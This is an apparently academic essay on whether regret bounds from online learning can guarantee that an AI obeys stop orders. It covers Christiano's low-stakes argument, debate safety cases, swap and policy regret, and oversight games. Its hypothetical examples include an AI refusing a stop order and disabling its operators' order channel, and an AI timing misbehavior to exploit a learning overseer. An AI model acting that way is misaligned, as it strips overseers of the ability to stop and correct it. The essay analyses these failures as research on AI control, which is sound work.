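*CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and regulating AI risk over time, explicitly cautions against inferring safety from low regret. Low total or average regret does not imply any particular probability that regulation will work at a given step, nor does it limit dangerous false negatives, in which a monitor misses a real hazard. To infer safety from low regret, a developer would also need a comparator that itself regulates effectively and assumptions that tie the system's behavior to the true risk. *CENTRY* therefore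 makes its safety results conditional on effective regulation and does not derive them from its learning results.

### A bound on expected regret says little about one run

Suppose there is a 2% chance that training leaves an AI with a flaw that makes it refuse every stop order, and that otherwise it obeys them all. Its expected number of refusals is one, which is within the small-loss limit of 1.1. Hedge at η = 1 has almost the same expected number, 0.96, but refuses more than three orders only about 0.15% of the time. The limit does not distinguish between the two systems because it applies only to expected refusals. If 1,000 companies each independently trained an AI with the 2% risk, about 20 of them would have a system that never stops when told to.

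Hedge avoids this pattern in the running example because it makes a new random choice in every round and its chance of refusing falls quickly. Many algorithms that learn from bandit feedback do worse. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that if an algorithm is designed to make expected regret as small as possible, growing only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, its regret across runs necessarily has the very heavy tail of a truncated Cauchy distribution. In such a tail, a regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

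Suppose the chance that regret exceeds x is 1/x, up to a maximum regret of a million. The mean is only about 15, but one run in 100,000 has a regret above 100,000. The root mean square, which gives large values more weight, is about 1,400. A developer who tested such an algorithm in 100 runs would probably never see a regret above 100,000.

Fan and Glynn also find that regret can grow much faster than the standard theory predicts if the algorithm's assumptions about the problem are slightly wrong. They can make the tail lighter by having the algorithm explore more, which for stop orders would mean deliberately refusing more often.

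A designer could ask for a bound that holds with high probability instead of in expectation. That limits regret in, say, 99% of runs but not in the other 1%. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound while its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because regret in the rare bad runs is so large.

### Christiano's low-stakes case

These objections are strongest when a single decision can do great harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that researchers first solve alignment for low-stakes situations, because average performance is the right target there. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that no AI system be able to corrupt its training or take control faster than its developers can collect new data and retrain it.

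Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y in round t and behaves as an aligned model would in every later round. ρ is the largest difference the choice of y can make to U_t in any round. The delay k is the number of rounds before feedback can take effect, so training on the data up to round t is complete in time for round t + k. Christiano aims to keep the AI's total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved.

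The argument is easiest to follow for k = 1, with y*_t for the output an aligned model would give in round t:

1. If the AI were aligned from the start, the expected value would be U_1(y*_1).
2. The value it actually reaches is U_T(y_T).
3. For every round, U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)) = U_t(y_t), because both sides describe an AI that acts as it did up to round t and is aligned afterwards.
4. The total shortfall, U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T), is therefore the sum over all rounds of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t).

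Each term in that sum is the loss from one decision and is at most ρ. If the developer can measure these losses and trains the model on them with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a little after each batch of data, then online learning theory limits the sum to the order of ρ√T. This requires that the loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed. A loss is convex if it is shaped like a single bowl, so that moving downhill always leads toward the lowest point. Christiano expects the same argument to give ρk√T for longer delays.

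Christiano acknowledges that neural networks do not have convex losses, so there is no theorem for them. He expects a similar bound to hold in practice against the best model that training can find, because anything that keeps training from finding a better aligned model should also limit an unaligned one.

The low-stakes argument makes the problem of scale explicit by including ρ in the bound. If a refusal would let the AI disable its own training, the harm from all later rounds counts toward the ρ of that one decision. The table applies the bound to a million rounds worth 1 unit each, treating the unknown constant in front of ρk√T as 1.

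| Largest stake, ρ | Delay, k | Bound after a million rounds | Share of the total value | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 100% | 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 billion | 10,000 times the total | 10¹⁸ |

The first row could describe an assistant that sorts email, with a developer who retrains it after every ten messages. A refusal to stop would waste one message's worth of work, so even frequent refusals would add up to a tolerable loss. In the second row the stakes are the same, but the developer retrains too slowly for the bound to be useful within a million rounds. In the third row, which uses the catastrophic refusal from earlier, the bound becomes useful only after a quintillion rounds, and the system would have to survive its mistakes until then.

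Christiano thinks low-stakes problems can still lead to very bad outcomes. Even if strong safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, people might approve each step without understanding it. In his argument, average performance is enough only if the developer has an objective that captures what people want. He hoped to isolate the problem of finding that objective, and he leaves avoiding catastrophes as a separate problem.

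*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting designed to meet the low-stakes condition. An AI does research for an AI company inside a data center with no outside connection. It works on a question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Then the developers reset the data center. They train the AI through debate and continue this training during deployment. In each debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner.

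The judge will sometimes reward wrong answers, so Buhl and colleagues allow for a remaining error rate ε′. Their regret bound is then of order ρk√T + ρε′T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000 after a million rounds, and 1 million and 10 million after ten billion. Because the second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, average regret may never fall below 0.001, so the system is not guaranteed to be no-regret.

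Safety then depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause unacceptable harm. Suppose a research run consists of 1,000 actions and each is bad with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. If sabotage takes three bad actions, the chance of at least three in the run is about 8%. If it takes ten, the chance is about one in nine million. These figures depend heavily on independence. Without it, an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 such runs could mean 1,000 bad actions in a single run and none in the rest.

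Buhl and colleagues assume each error causes as much harm as possible and rely on the resets to keep the AI from coordinating across runs. They list ways this could fail, such as the AI interfering with the reset. They think the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a developer could no longer count on further training to correct errors.

### Regret that comes due after deployment

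Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, questioned Christiano about this kind of guarantee in an online discussion. Dai first asked whether a developer could use up the allowed regret during training. If the bound grows like √T and the learner has already reached it, the learner can add little regret afterwards. After a million rounds, the square-root bound in the running example is 589 and grows by only about 0.0003 per round, so a learner that had reached it could add at most about one refusal in every 3,400 further rounds.

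Christiano agreed with the mathematics but called the plan extremely infeasible, because the developer would have to know the exact bound and find all the model's possible mistakes in training. Dai replied that the unused part of the bound then becomes a problem. A model whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. In the running example, an AI that finished training with zero regret could refuse all 50 stop orders after deployment and use less than a tenth of the regret the bound allows.

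Christiano accepted that a model could fail 1,000 times in a row. He said a developer would then have to run it 1,001 times to be sure of one good result, which would probably be a tiny fraction of all its training. This answer works well for a task that can be repeated safely, such as searching for flaws in another model, but not for an order to shut down before something irreversible happens.

A change in circumstances can also produce many refusals with hardly any regret, as happened when mistaken orders came before valid ones. If the AI met 50 forged orders in testing and 50 genuine ones after deployment, Hedge with η = 1 would refuse about 49.5 of the genuine orders in expectation. Its regret would be only about 0.5, because always complying and always continuing would each have been wrong 50 times. In the same discussion, Dai raised the general issue that a regret bound compares the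 learner only with a given set of alternatives, while people care about its absolute performance. Christiano agreed that one must also show that some alternative in the set performs well.

Dai still worried that an AI might incur the regret left over from training when it is working much faster than people can supply feedback. Developers would then have to slow the AI down and fall behind their competitors, or carry on without enough oversight. Christiano conceded that a model could perform badly in new circumstances until it gets more training. He added that this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one can get new training data from the world without waiting for people. He was fairly optimistic that people would need to answer only very simple questions, or none at all, and put the chance of that above 50% if his broader training scheme worked at all.

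Christiano did not rely on regret bounds for irreversible failures. He noted that a model that does well on average in training could perform arbitrarily badly once deployed, and that corrective data generally comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. He separately demanded a model that never fails in a way people could not recover from, even in the laboratory. He thought this might be achievable because such a model can stay well away from anything irreversibly destructive and does not have to get every decision exactly right.

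Average performance still matters in that plan. One AI would search repeatedly for inputs on which another behaves badly. If the searcher fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are useless, but this does not mean the tested model fails on 10% of its inputs. Dai objected that a searcher that works for most models might fail for the one that matters. Christiano answered that the developer would run the search repeatedly on the current model, so persistent failure there would lower the searcher's average. Once a model seemed safe, the developer could freeze it and keep testing it for much longer.

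Another participant doubted that catastrophe avoidance can be a separate, limited task for an AI that helps with something like preventing nuclear war. Splitting the work into many small decisions and taking votes protects against independent errors, but errors from a shared flaw can occur together. Christiano agreed that the risk can't be completely isolated.

### An overseer who trusts the average

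Averages can mislead the human overseer too. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the AI may go ahead or ask, and the human may trust or oversee, as in the Oversight Game. Here, though, each side knows something the other does not. Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this, but she knows how much each result matters to her.

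If the shelf is sound, the fast grab is worth +430 on average. If the bracket is damaged, the stack topples 70% of the time at a cost of 1,000, and the robot drops the item 20% of the time at a cost of 700, for an average of −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she values the proposal at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

Tong calls the operator myopic if she relies on this estimate and does not treat a question from the robot as evidence. She then trusts the robot as long as she puts the chance of damage at no more than about 34%. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask. It goes ahead with the grab even when it knows the bracket is damaged, although she would stop it if she knew this too.

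The remedy is to make the robot's question informative. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the operator can stop it every time it asks, whatever her initial estimate of the risk. The robot does not know whether this operator minds the damage enough to stop it, but asking is worthwhile if it puts the probability that she does above about 12%. At Tong's figure of 50%, the arrangement raises the expected payoff by 96 per round.

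In a repeated version where the bracket stays damaged, a myopic operator eventually learns from the accidents. Nine in ten dangerous grabs produce a result that never happens with a sound shelf, so she needs only about 1.1 grabs on average to discover the damage, at an expected loss of about 930. If the damage were subtler and each round gave her only 0.01 units of evidence, measured as the average change in the log-odds of damage, she would need at least 18 rounds on average. The robot can speed this up by asking, because she takes its first question into account from the next round on, even though she ignores it at the time.

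Suppose the operator faces 1,000 different racks, of which 300 are damaged. If she always trusts the robot, she gains 301,000 from the sound racks and loses 252,000 on the damaged ones, for a net gain of 49,000. Her regret is zero because overseeing has an effect only when the robot asks, and it never does, so switching to "always oversee" would not have changed the result of any round. If the robot asked about every damaged rack and she stopped it each time, she would end up with 271,000. Regret would include this difference of 222,000 only if the comparison let the robot respond to her change of behavior.

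## Swap regret and what it adds

Under external regret, good results in some rounds can offset refusals in others. Swap regret is stricter because it evaluates each action separately. It measures how much loss the AI would have avoided by replacing each action with a better one in every round where it took that action. This stricter measure is most clearly needed when both the AI and the human learn.

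Suppose both players play many rounds, and we record how often each pair of actions occurred. As Hartline explains, neither player has external regret exactly when this record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator then draws a pair of actions from the record and privately tells each player its own action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing from the mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, no player would gain by deviating even after hearing its action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

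### Refusing every order without regret

An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever the other player does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, so having no regret doesn't guarantee that a learner will drop them. In their example, two players gain by making the same choice, and each has a slightly worse copy of every choice.

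The same example applies to stop orders. Suppose in each of the 50 rounds with an order, an AI sends a robot to one of two sites, and the human then orders the robot by radio to halt. The AI scores 1 if the robot is at the human's site and loses 0.2 if it refuses the order.

| The AI's action | Human at site A | Human at site B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and comply | 1 | 0 |
| Go to A and refuse | 0.8 | −0.2 |
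| Go to B and comply | 0 | 1 |
| Go to B and refuse | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Refusing is dominated, because complying at the same site always earns 0.2 more. If the human alternates between the sites, and the AI always picks the right one but refuses every order, the AI earns 50 × 0.8 = 40. The best fixed action, such as always going to A and complying, would have earned 25. The AI's external regret is therefore −15, although it refused all 50 orders. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's version, the other player also takes dominated actions, and the example works for any penalty up to 0.5.

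This record is not a correlated equilibrium. Before hearing from the mediator, the AI would accept the arrangement because it gets the robot to the right site. After hearing "go to A and refuse", the AI would know that the human is at A and would do better to go there and comply. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* that coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't account for what a player's assigned action reveals about the other players.

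The problem persists in smooth games, the class for which Roughgarden's bound on total cost holds. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (July 2026) that no-regret algorithms in such games can play dominated actions in every round. In one of their examples, two players each choose one of two resources, and a resource's cost to each user equals the number of players using it. A player can also add a useless third resource at a fixed cost, say 0.2. The players alternate between the two main resources, never sharing one, and always add the useless one. Each player's cost is 1.2 per round, while sticking to one main resource without the extra would have cost 1.5 on average.

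The record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at the rate 1/T, faster than the usual 1/√T. It also looks efficient, since the players' combined cost is 2.4 per round, compared with a possible minimum of 2 and an upper limit of 5 from the price-of-anarchy guarantee for this kind of game.

The algorithms in the proof are artificial. Each player follows a script as long as the costs it observes match the script, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm if they don't. The switch keeps its regret low against every possible opponent. But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that several ordinary learning rules, including Hedge, eventually abandon dominated actions in two-player games. In the robot example, each order multiplies the weight of refusing, relative to complying at the same site, by e^(−0.2η). At η = 1, Hedge therefore refuses about 3.7 of the 50 orders in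 expectation, while a scripted learner could refuse all 50. Both are no-regret, so a developer who knows only that a system has low external regret can't tell which of them it resembles.

### A separate comparison for each action

Let π be a rule that assigns every action a replacement, which may be the action itself. Swap regret is

S_T = max over π of the sum over all rounds of [ℓ_t(a_t) − ℓ_t(π(a_t))].

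External regret considers only the rules that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large as external regret. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces the idea of swap regret to work on forecasting. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster regrets not having said 40% on those days, however good the other forecasts were.

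In the robot example, replacing each refusal with compliance at the same site would have saved 0.2 per order. Swap regret is therefore 10 after 50 orders and grows in proportion to the number of orders. A learner with no swap regret can't keep refusing in this way.

The same argument works whenever refusing is dominated. Suppose every refusal loses at least D more than the corresponding way of complying. Replacing all refusals at once then saves at least D for each, so

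expected refusals ≤ (bound on expected swap regret) / D.

The corresponding limit for external regret also required that the AI never do better than the comparator in any other round. Swap regret doesn't need that condition, because the replacement rule leaves every other round unchanged. A new AI therefore can't offset refusals by doing ordinary work better than its predecessor. With external regret, a designer could get similar protection by adding the policy "go where the human is and comply" to the comparators, but would have to think of that policy first. Swap regret avoids this problem because it derives its comparators from what the AI did.

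When every player has no swap regret, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium, and no correlated equilibrium gives positive probability to a strictly dominated action. Weaker requirements may not rule out such actions. Common gradient-based learning rules automatically keep an intermediate measure, called proximal regret, low. But Piliouras and colleagues give a three-action game in which an action that is always worse than another by 0.2 can still make up 20% of play when proximal regret is low.

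### The Blum–Mansour reduction

One way to keep swap regret low is to run Hedge with every possible replacement rule as an option. With N actions there are N^N rules, so ten actions already give ten billion. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a method that needs only N copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Hartline sets it out for payoffs, and in terms of losses it works as follows:

1. Start one copy of the algorithm for each action. Copy i is responsible for the learner's use of action i.
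2. In each round, let every copy i recommend a probability distribution q_i over all the actions.
3. Find a distribution p for which p_j = p_1 q_1(j) + … + p_N q_N(j) for every action j.
4. Draw the learner's action from p.
5. Observe the losses of all the actions, multiply them by p_i, and give the result to copy i as its feedback.

For example, suppose the copy for complying assigns complying a probability of 90%, and the copy for refusing assigns it 60%. Step 3 then gives a probability of 6/7 for complying, since 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.6 = 6/7. A solution always exists because p is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, meaning that one more step of the chain leaves it unchanged.

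Because of step 3, drawing an action from p is equivalent to drawing a copy from p and following its recommendation. The learner's expected loss is therefore the sum of the losses assigned to the copies. If each copy has an external regret of at most R, copy i loses at most R more than it would have lost by always recommending π(i). Summed over all N copies, this means the learner loses at most N × R more than it would have with the replacement rule π, so its swap regret is at most N × R.

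Hartline's version of this bound is 2N√(T ln N) when the base algorithm is Hedge and losses are between 0 and 1. A more careful choice of base algorithm lowers it to 2√(TN ln N). For four actions and a million rounds, these bounds are about 9,400 and 4,700.

The improved bound implies that a learner needs on the order of N ln N/ε² rounds to reduce its average swap regret to ε. Reducing average external regret to ε takes only about ln N/ε² rounds, and for years nobody knew whether the gap was necessary. In 2023, Dagan and colleagues, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found algorithms for which the number of rounds grows only as a power of ln N, though the exponent is about 1/ε. Dagan and colleagues' method, TreeSwap, converts any algorithm with an average external regret of ε′ after M rounds into one whose average swap regret is at most ε′ + 1/d after M^d rounds.

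The improvement is large when there are many actions and the target is loose. With a million actions and a target of 0.5, TreeSwap with Hedge needs about 15 million rounds and the Blum–Mansour method about 220 million. With a target of 0.1, the Blum–Mansour method needs about 5.5 billion rounds, while the TreeSwap guarantee requires more than 10⁵⁰. Both 2023 papers prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can avoid this kind of trade-off.

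For stop orders, the target for average swap regret has to be very small, because an AI that refuses all 50 orders in a million rounds, at a loss of 1 each, adds only 0.00005 to that average. The 2023 guarantees also apply to the learner's loss averaged over its action probabilities. Peng and Rubinstein note that the Blum–Mansour rate is already optimal if the learner must commit to an actual action in each round and the other party can react to its earlier actions.

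The newer methods matter more for systems with very many possible actions. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a player choosing among all possible settings of a neural network, where a bound that grows with N is useless. Their reduction works even for infinitely many actions, as long as some algorithm achieves no external regret. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) uses a different method for large games in which only a small, unknown set of actions matters. Its algorithm maintains a running estimate of that set and runs the Blum–Mansour copies only for the actions in the estimate.

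### Manipulating an overseer who learns

Swap regret also matters for the human overseer. If the overseer learns by a known rule, an AI could plan its behavior to exploit that rule. The benchmark for this is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to one strategy throughout, possibly a mixed one, when the other player best responds to it.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much a player who plans ahead, the "optimizer", can get from a learner over many rounds. They found that, under mild conditions, the optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. Against many standard learning rules, it can get much more by changing its behavior partway through.

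Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the learner has three actions. They do not discuss oversight, but the learner's payoffs fit an overseer who can trust an AI, monitor it or stop it. The table below applies their game to this case, with the AI as the optimizer. Each cell gives the AI's payoff and then the overseer's. The 0.01 stands in for a small number that depends on the learning rule.

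| | Overseer trusts | Overseer monitors | Overseer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI behaves** | 0, +0.01 | −2, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **AI misbehaves** | 0, −1 | +2, 0 | −2, +1 |

Monitoring here means repairing any damage while letting the AI continue. The AI's payoffs are less realistic, because it gains from misbehaving only when the overseer monitors it. It would be more realistic to also give the AI a payoff of 2 for misbehaving when the overseer trusts it, and this would raise its Stackelberg value only from 0 to about 0.02.

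The Stackelberg value is 0. If the AI commits to misbehaving more than half the time, the overseer's best response is to stop it, and the AI gets −2. If the AI commits to misbehaving half the time or less, it gets at most 0 when the overseer monitors it and always 0 when the overseer trusts it.

Now suppose the overseer learns after every round what each action would have earned, and always picks the one that would have earned the most so far. The AI behaves for 500,000 rounds and then misbehaves for another 500,000. The table shows what each fixed action would have earned the overseer up to that point.

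| After round | Trust | Monitor | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −500,000 |
| 505,000 | 0 | 0 | −495,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −495,000 | 0 | 0 |

She trusts the AI for the first half and for the first 5,000 rounds of misbehavior, then starts to monitor. Stopping is now the best response in every round, but its total starts far behind, because stopping would have been a mistake for so long, and catches up only in the last round. The AI therefore misbehaves under monitoring for 495,000 rounds and earns 2 each time, for a total of 990,000.

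The overseer has no external regret, because her total is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. Her swap regret is 495,000, because she would have earned that much more by stopping the AI in every round in which she monitored it.

Hedge switches less sharply, but the outcome is similar. With the learning rate that gives the square-root bound, the AI would still earn about 890,000. Deng and colleagues prove the result for all "mean-based" rules, which almost never choose an action whose past total is well below the best action's. These rules include Hedge and common variants of Exp3.

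If the overseer uses the Blum–Mansour method instead, her swap regret is at most about 7,300 over the million rounds, allowing for payoffs that range from −1 to 1. In the rounds when she monitors, the AI earns twice what she would have gained by stopping it. It earns nothing when she trusts it and loses when she stops it. Its total is therefore at most about 14,500, compared with 990,000 against the overseer who followed past totals.

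The general proof by Deng and colleagues groups the rounds by the learner's action and, for each action, takes the average mix of moves the optimizer made in those rounds. If the action is a best response to that mix, the optimizer's average payoff there can't exceed the Stackelberg value, by the definition of that value. If the action isn't a best response, the learner would have earned more over those rounds by switching to another action, so low swap regret limits how many such rounds there can be. The optimizer's total payoff is therefore at most the Stackelberg value times T, plus an amount that grows more slowly than T.

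*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves a converse: if a learning algorithm has a swap regret of R on some sequence, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole run. Swap regret is therefore a nearly exact measure of how far an opponent can exploit a learner. But the proof tailors the game to the algorithm's weakness, so an overseer with high swap regret may still be safe in the game she actually faces.

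Mansour and colleagues also studied learners with private information, such as an overseer who alone knows how urgent the work is in each round. They give a game in which an optimizer still gains heavily against a learner that runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each situation. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low prevents this. The best bound they prove for it grows with V, the number of ways to assign an action to every situation. With three actions and ten situations, V is 59,049. If the unknown constant in the bound is 1, the bound allows regret of about 805,000 over a million rounds, which is almost no guarantee.

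Piliouras and colleagues cite 2025 research that extends swap regret to games with several stages and hidden information. They also cite a 2025 result that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does better against some opponents without doing worse against others. Hartline's 2026 review connects resistance to manipulation with the regulation of pricing algorithms, which regulators suspect of learning to collude.

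### Where swap regret changes little

Swap regret adds nothing when the only two actions are complying and continuing. A replacement rule can then leave both actions unchanged, map both to the same one, or exchange them. Deng and colleagues point out that the regret for the exchange is the sum of the regrets for always complying and always continuing. If both of those grow more slowly than T, so does swap regret, so every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner.

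The earlier failures with two actions therefore remain. An AI that learned from 50 forged orders to refuse nearly all of the next 50 genuine ones would have a swap regret of only about 1. It responds to both kinds of order with the same action, continuing, so its correct refusals offset the wrong ones. Using the Blum–Mansour method on these two actions would weaken the guarantee in the running example, because each copy would have its own small-loss limit of 1.1, doubling the limit on expected refusals to 2.2.

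With more actions, swap regret makes dominated refusals rare over a long run, but if only 50 rounds contain a stop order, the bound can still permit a refusal in every one. For four actions and a million rounds, the bound is 4,700. A designer could lower it to about 33 by using a separate learner for the 50 stop-order rounds. Even if each refusal lost the full unit, that would allow 33 refusals out of 50.

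In the oversight game, low swap regret limits how much the AI gains but not how often it misbehaves. An AI that committed to its Stackelberg strategy would misbehave in half of all rounds, as often as in the manipulation, while the overseer monitored every round. It would earn 0, the same as if it behaved well and the overseer trusted it, so it would have little reason to do this. But an AI that doesn't care about these payoffs could do it anyway. Rare misbehavior also goes unchecked, because trust is still the overseer's best action when the AI misbehaves in fewer than about one round in 101.

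Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, low swap regret doesn't rule out bad equilibria either, such as the one at the edge of the lava in the Oversight Game. It also doesn't make behavior settle. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game in which six players with two actions each learn by a continuous-time version of Hedge. Average swap regret falls at the rate 1/T while play remains chaotic. The chaos requires a perfectly symmetric start, but when Piliouras and colleagues slightly disturbed the symmetry in simulations, play moved to different cycles depending on the disturbance.

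Swap regret takes the other party's behavior as given, so Tong's warehouse operator, who always trusts a robot that never asks, has no swap regret either.

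## Regret when the overseer reacts or a mistake cannot be undone

External regret, like swap regret, takes the other party's behavior as given, but a single refusal can change every later round. People may trust the AI less, retrain it, or lose the ability to stop it.

Suppose the operators in the running example notice a fault and issue the first stop order in round 20,000. The AI refuses and uses that round to disable the channel that carries their orders. Nothing else goes wrong in that round, so refusing has a loss of 0, the same as complying. From then on, the fault causes a loss of 0.1 in every round. The other 49 orders never reach the AI, so it makes no difference whether it would have complied with them.

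The AI's total loss is 98,000. If it had complied in round 20,000, the operators would have repaired the fault and the total loss would have been 0. Yet its external regret and swap regret are both zero, because "always comply" has the same loss as the AI in every round that happened. Counting refusals doesn't reveal the problem either, since the AI refused only once.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that counts this difference. Let f_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the loss in round t, which may now depend on everything the learner has done so far. The learner's policy regret is

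P_T = [f_1(a_1) + f_2(a_1, a_2) + … + f_T(a_1, …, a_T)] − min over y of [f_1(y) + f_2(y, y) + … + f_T(y, …, y)],

with the expected value of the first bracket if the learner randomizes. The second bracket is the loss of a learner that played y from the start, including the other party's reactions to y. In the example, policy regret is 98,000.

External regret uses f_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), y) in the second bracket instead. The comparator plays y while the other party keeps reacting to the learner's actual actions, which Arora and colleagues point out could never happen. They also note that a learner can "cheat" by making its comparators look bad. If some action always leads to a loss of 1 for every choice in the next round, a learner that repeats it forever has almost no regret, because every alternative would also lose 1 in each round after the first.

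External regret can also be high for a learner that behaves well. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who cooperate do better (0.6 each per round in their version) than two who defect (0.2 each). If both start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, they cooperate forever. But their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against a cooperator would have given a higher payoff in each one. An AI that complies in order to keep its overseer's trust can have similarly high external regret, because the measure ignores the trust it would have lost by refusing.

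In some cases no learner can keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each payoff depends on the current action and the previous two. The payoff is 0 if the previous two actions differed. If they were the same, it is 1/2 for repeating them and 1 for switching. Over a million rounds, a learner that always plays the same action earns about 500,000, which is the best possible. But its external regret is also about 500,000, because given the same history, a different action would have earned 1 in almost every round. A learner that alternates between two actions has almost no external regret, because its previous two actions always differ and so every choice earns 0. It also earns almost nothing, so its policy regret is about 500,000.

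The same paper shows that this conflict disappears in games where both players use stable no-regret rules, meaning rules whose choices would change little if the other player's last m moves had been different. Hedge and Exp3 are stable. An overseer who learns slowly reacts little to any few rounds, so an AI with low external regret also has low policy regret. However, the comparison in this result replaces only the learner's last m actions and keeps the earlier ones. For m = 10, the AI that disabled its stop channel would have a policy regret of 0.9 by this definition instead of 98,000, because the refusal soon falls outside the last 10 actions.

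### One action that fixes all later losses

Learning theorists call the source of the losses an adversary, even if it means no harm. An oblivious adversary ignores what the learner does, while an adaptive one may react to it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Their proof needs only one decision:

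1. Before the first round, the learner must assign probabilities to its actions. Let y be an action with a positive probability p. With two actions, one of them has a p of at least 1/2.
2. In the first round, every action has a loss of 0.
3. In every later round, all actions have a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and a loss of 0 if it wasn't.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), and nothing it learns after the first round can reduce this. It would have lost nothing by playing any other action from the start. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), or about 500,000 for a million rounds and p = 1/2. External regret is zero throughout because all actions have the same loss within any one round.

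Starting the AI with a strong preference for complying can reduce its expected policy regret, but the regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If refusing is fatal and the AI refuses with 1% probability, its expected policy regret is about 10,000 after a million rounds and 20,000 after two million. An AI that never refuses would avoid this, but it would lose 1 in every later round if complying were fatal. The proof covers both possibilities because it assumes that the learner has no advance information about which action is fatal.

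In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in language-model agents. They consider a coding agent whose configuration (its instructions and model version) is picked by a selection rule before each task. Each new configuration inherits the workspace that earlier ones left behind. For any such rule, they construct an environment with two configurations in which expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2.

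### Playing in blocks

The proof depends on an opponent that never forgets the first action. An adversary has a memory of m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m before it. Against such an adversary, Arora, Dekel and Tewari can turn any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
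2. At the start of each block, let the original algorithm pick an action, and repeat that action for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss over the block as its only feedback.

After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the loss is what it would have been if the learner had always played that action. Earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds, by at most 1 each, which adds up to Tm/τ over all the blocks. The original algorithm makes T/τ choices, each of which counts for τ rounds. If its external regret after J choices is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

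τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where the last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm learns from fewer choices. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length grows like T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the bound grows like T^(1/(2−q)). For Exp3, q = 1/2, so the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Leaving out constants, the best block length for a million rounds is 100 rounds, and the bound rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

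The constants matter if the memory is long. The table uses the bound that Arora and colleagues quote for Exp3, with two actions, a million rounds and the best block length for each memory length m.

| Earlier actions that affect the loss, m | Block length, τ | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 345 | 87,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,400 | 411,000 |
| 10,000 | 34,500 | 903,000 |

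In the last row, the bound is close to a million, which is the most the learner could lose. An AI that makes one decision per second gets through 10,000 rounds in less than three hours, so the guarantee is almost useless if the overseer still remembers a refusal the next morning.

Blocks are also awkward for an AI that has to obey stop orders. If the action for a block is to continue, the AI continues until the block ends, even if a human orders it to stop in every round.

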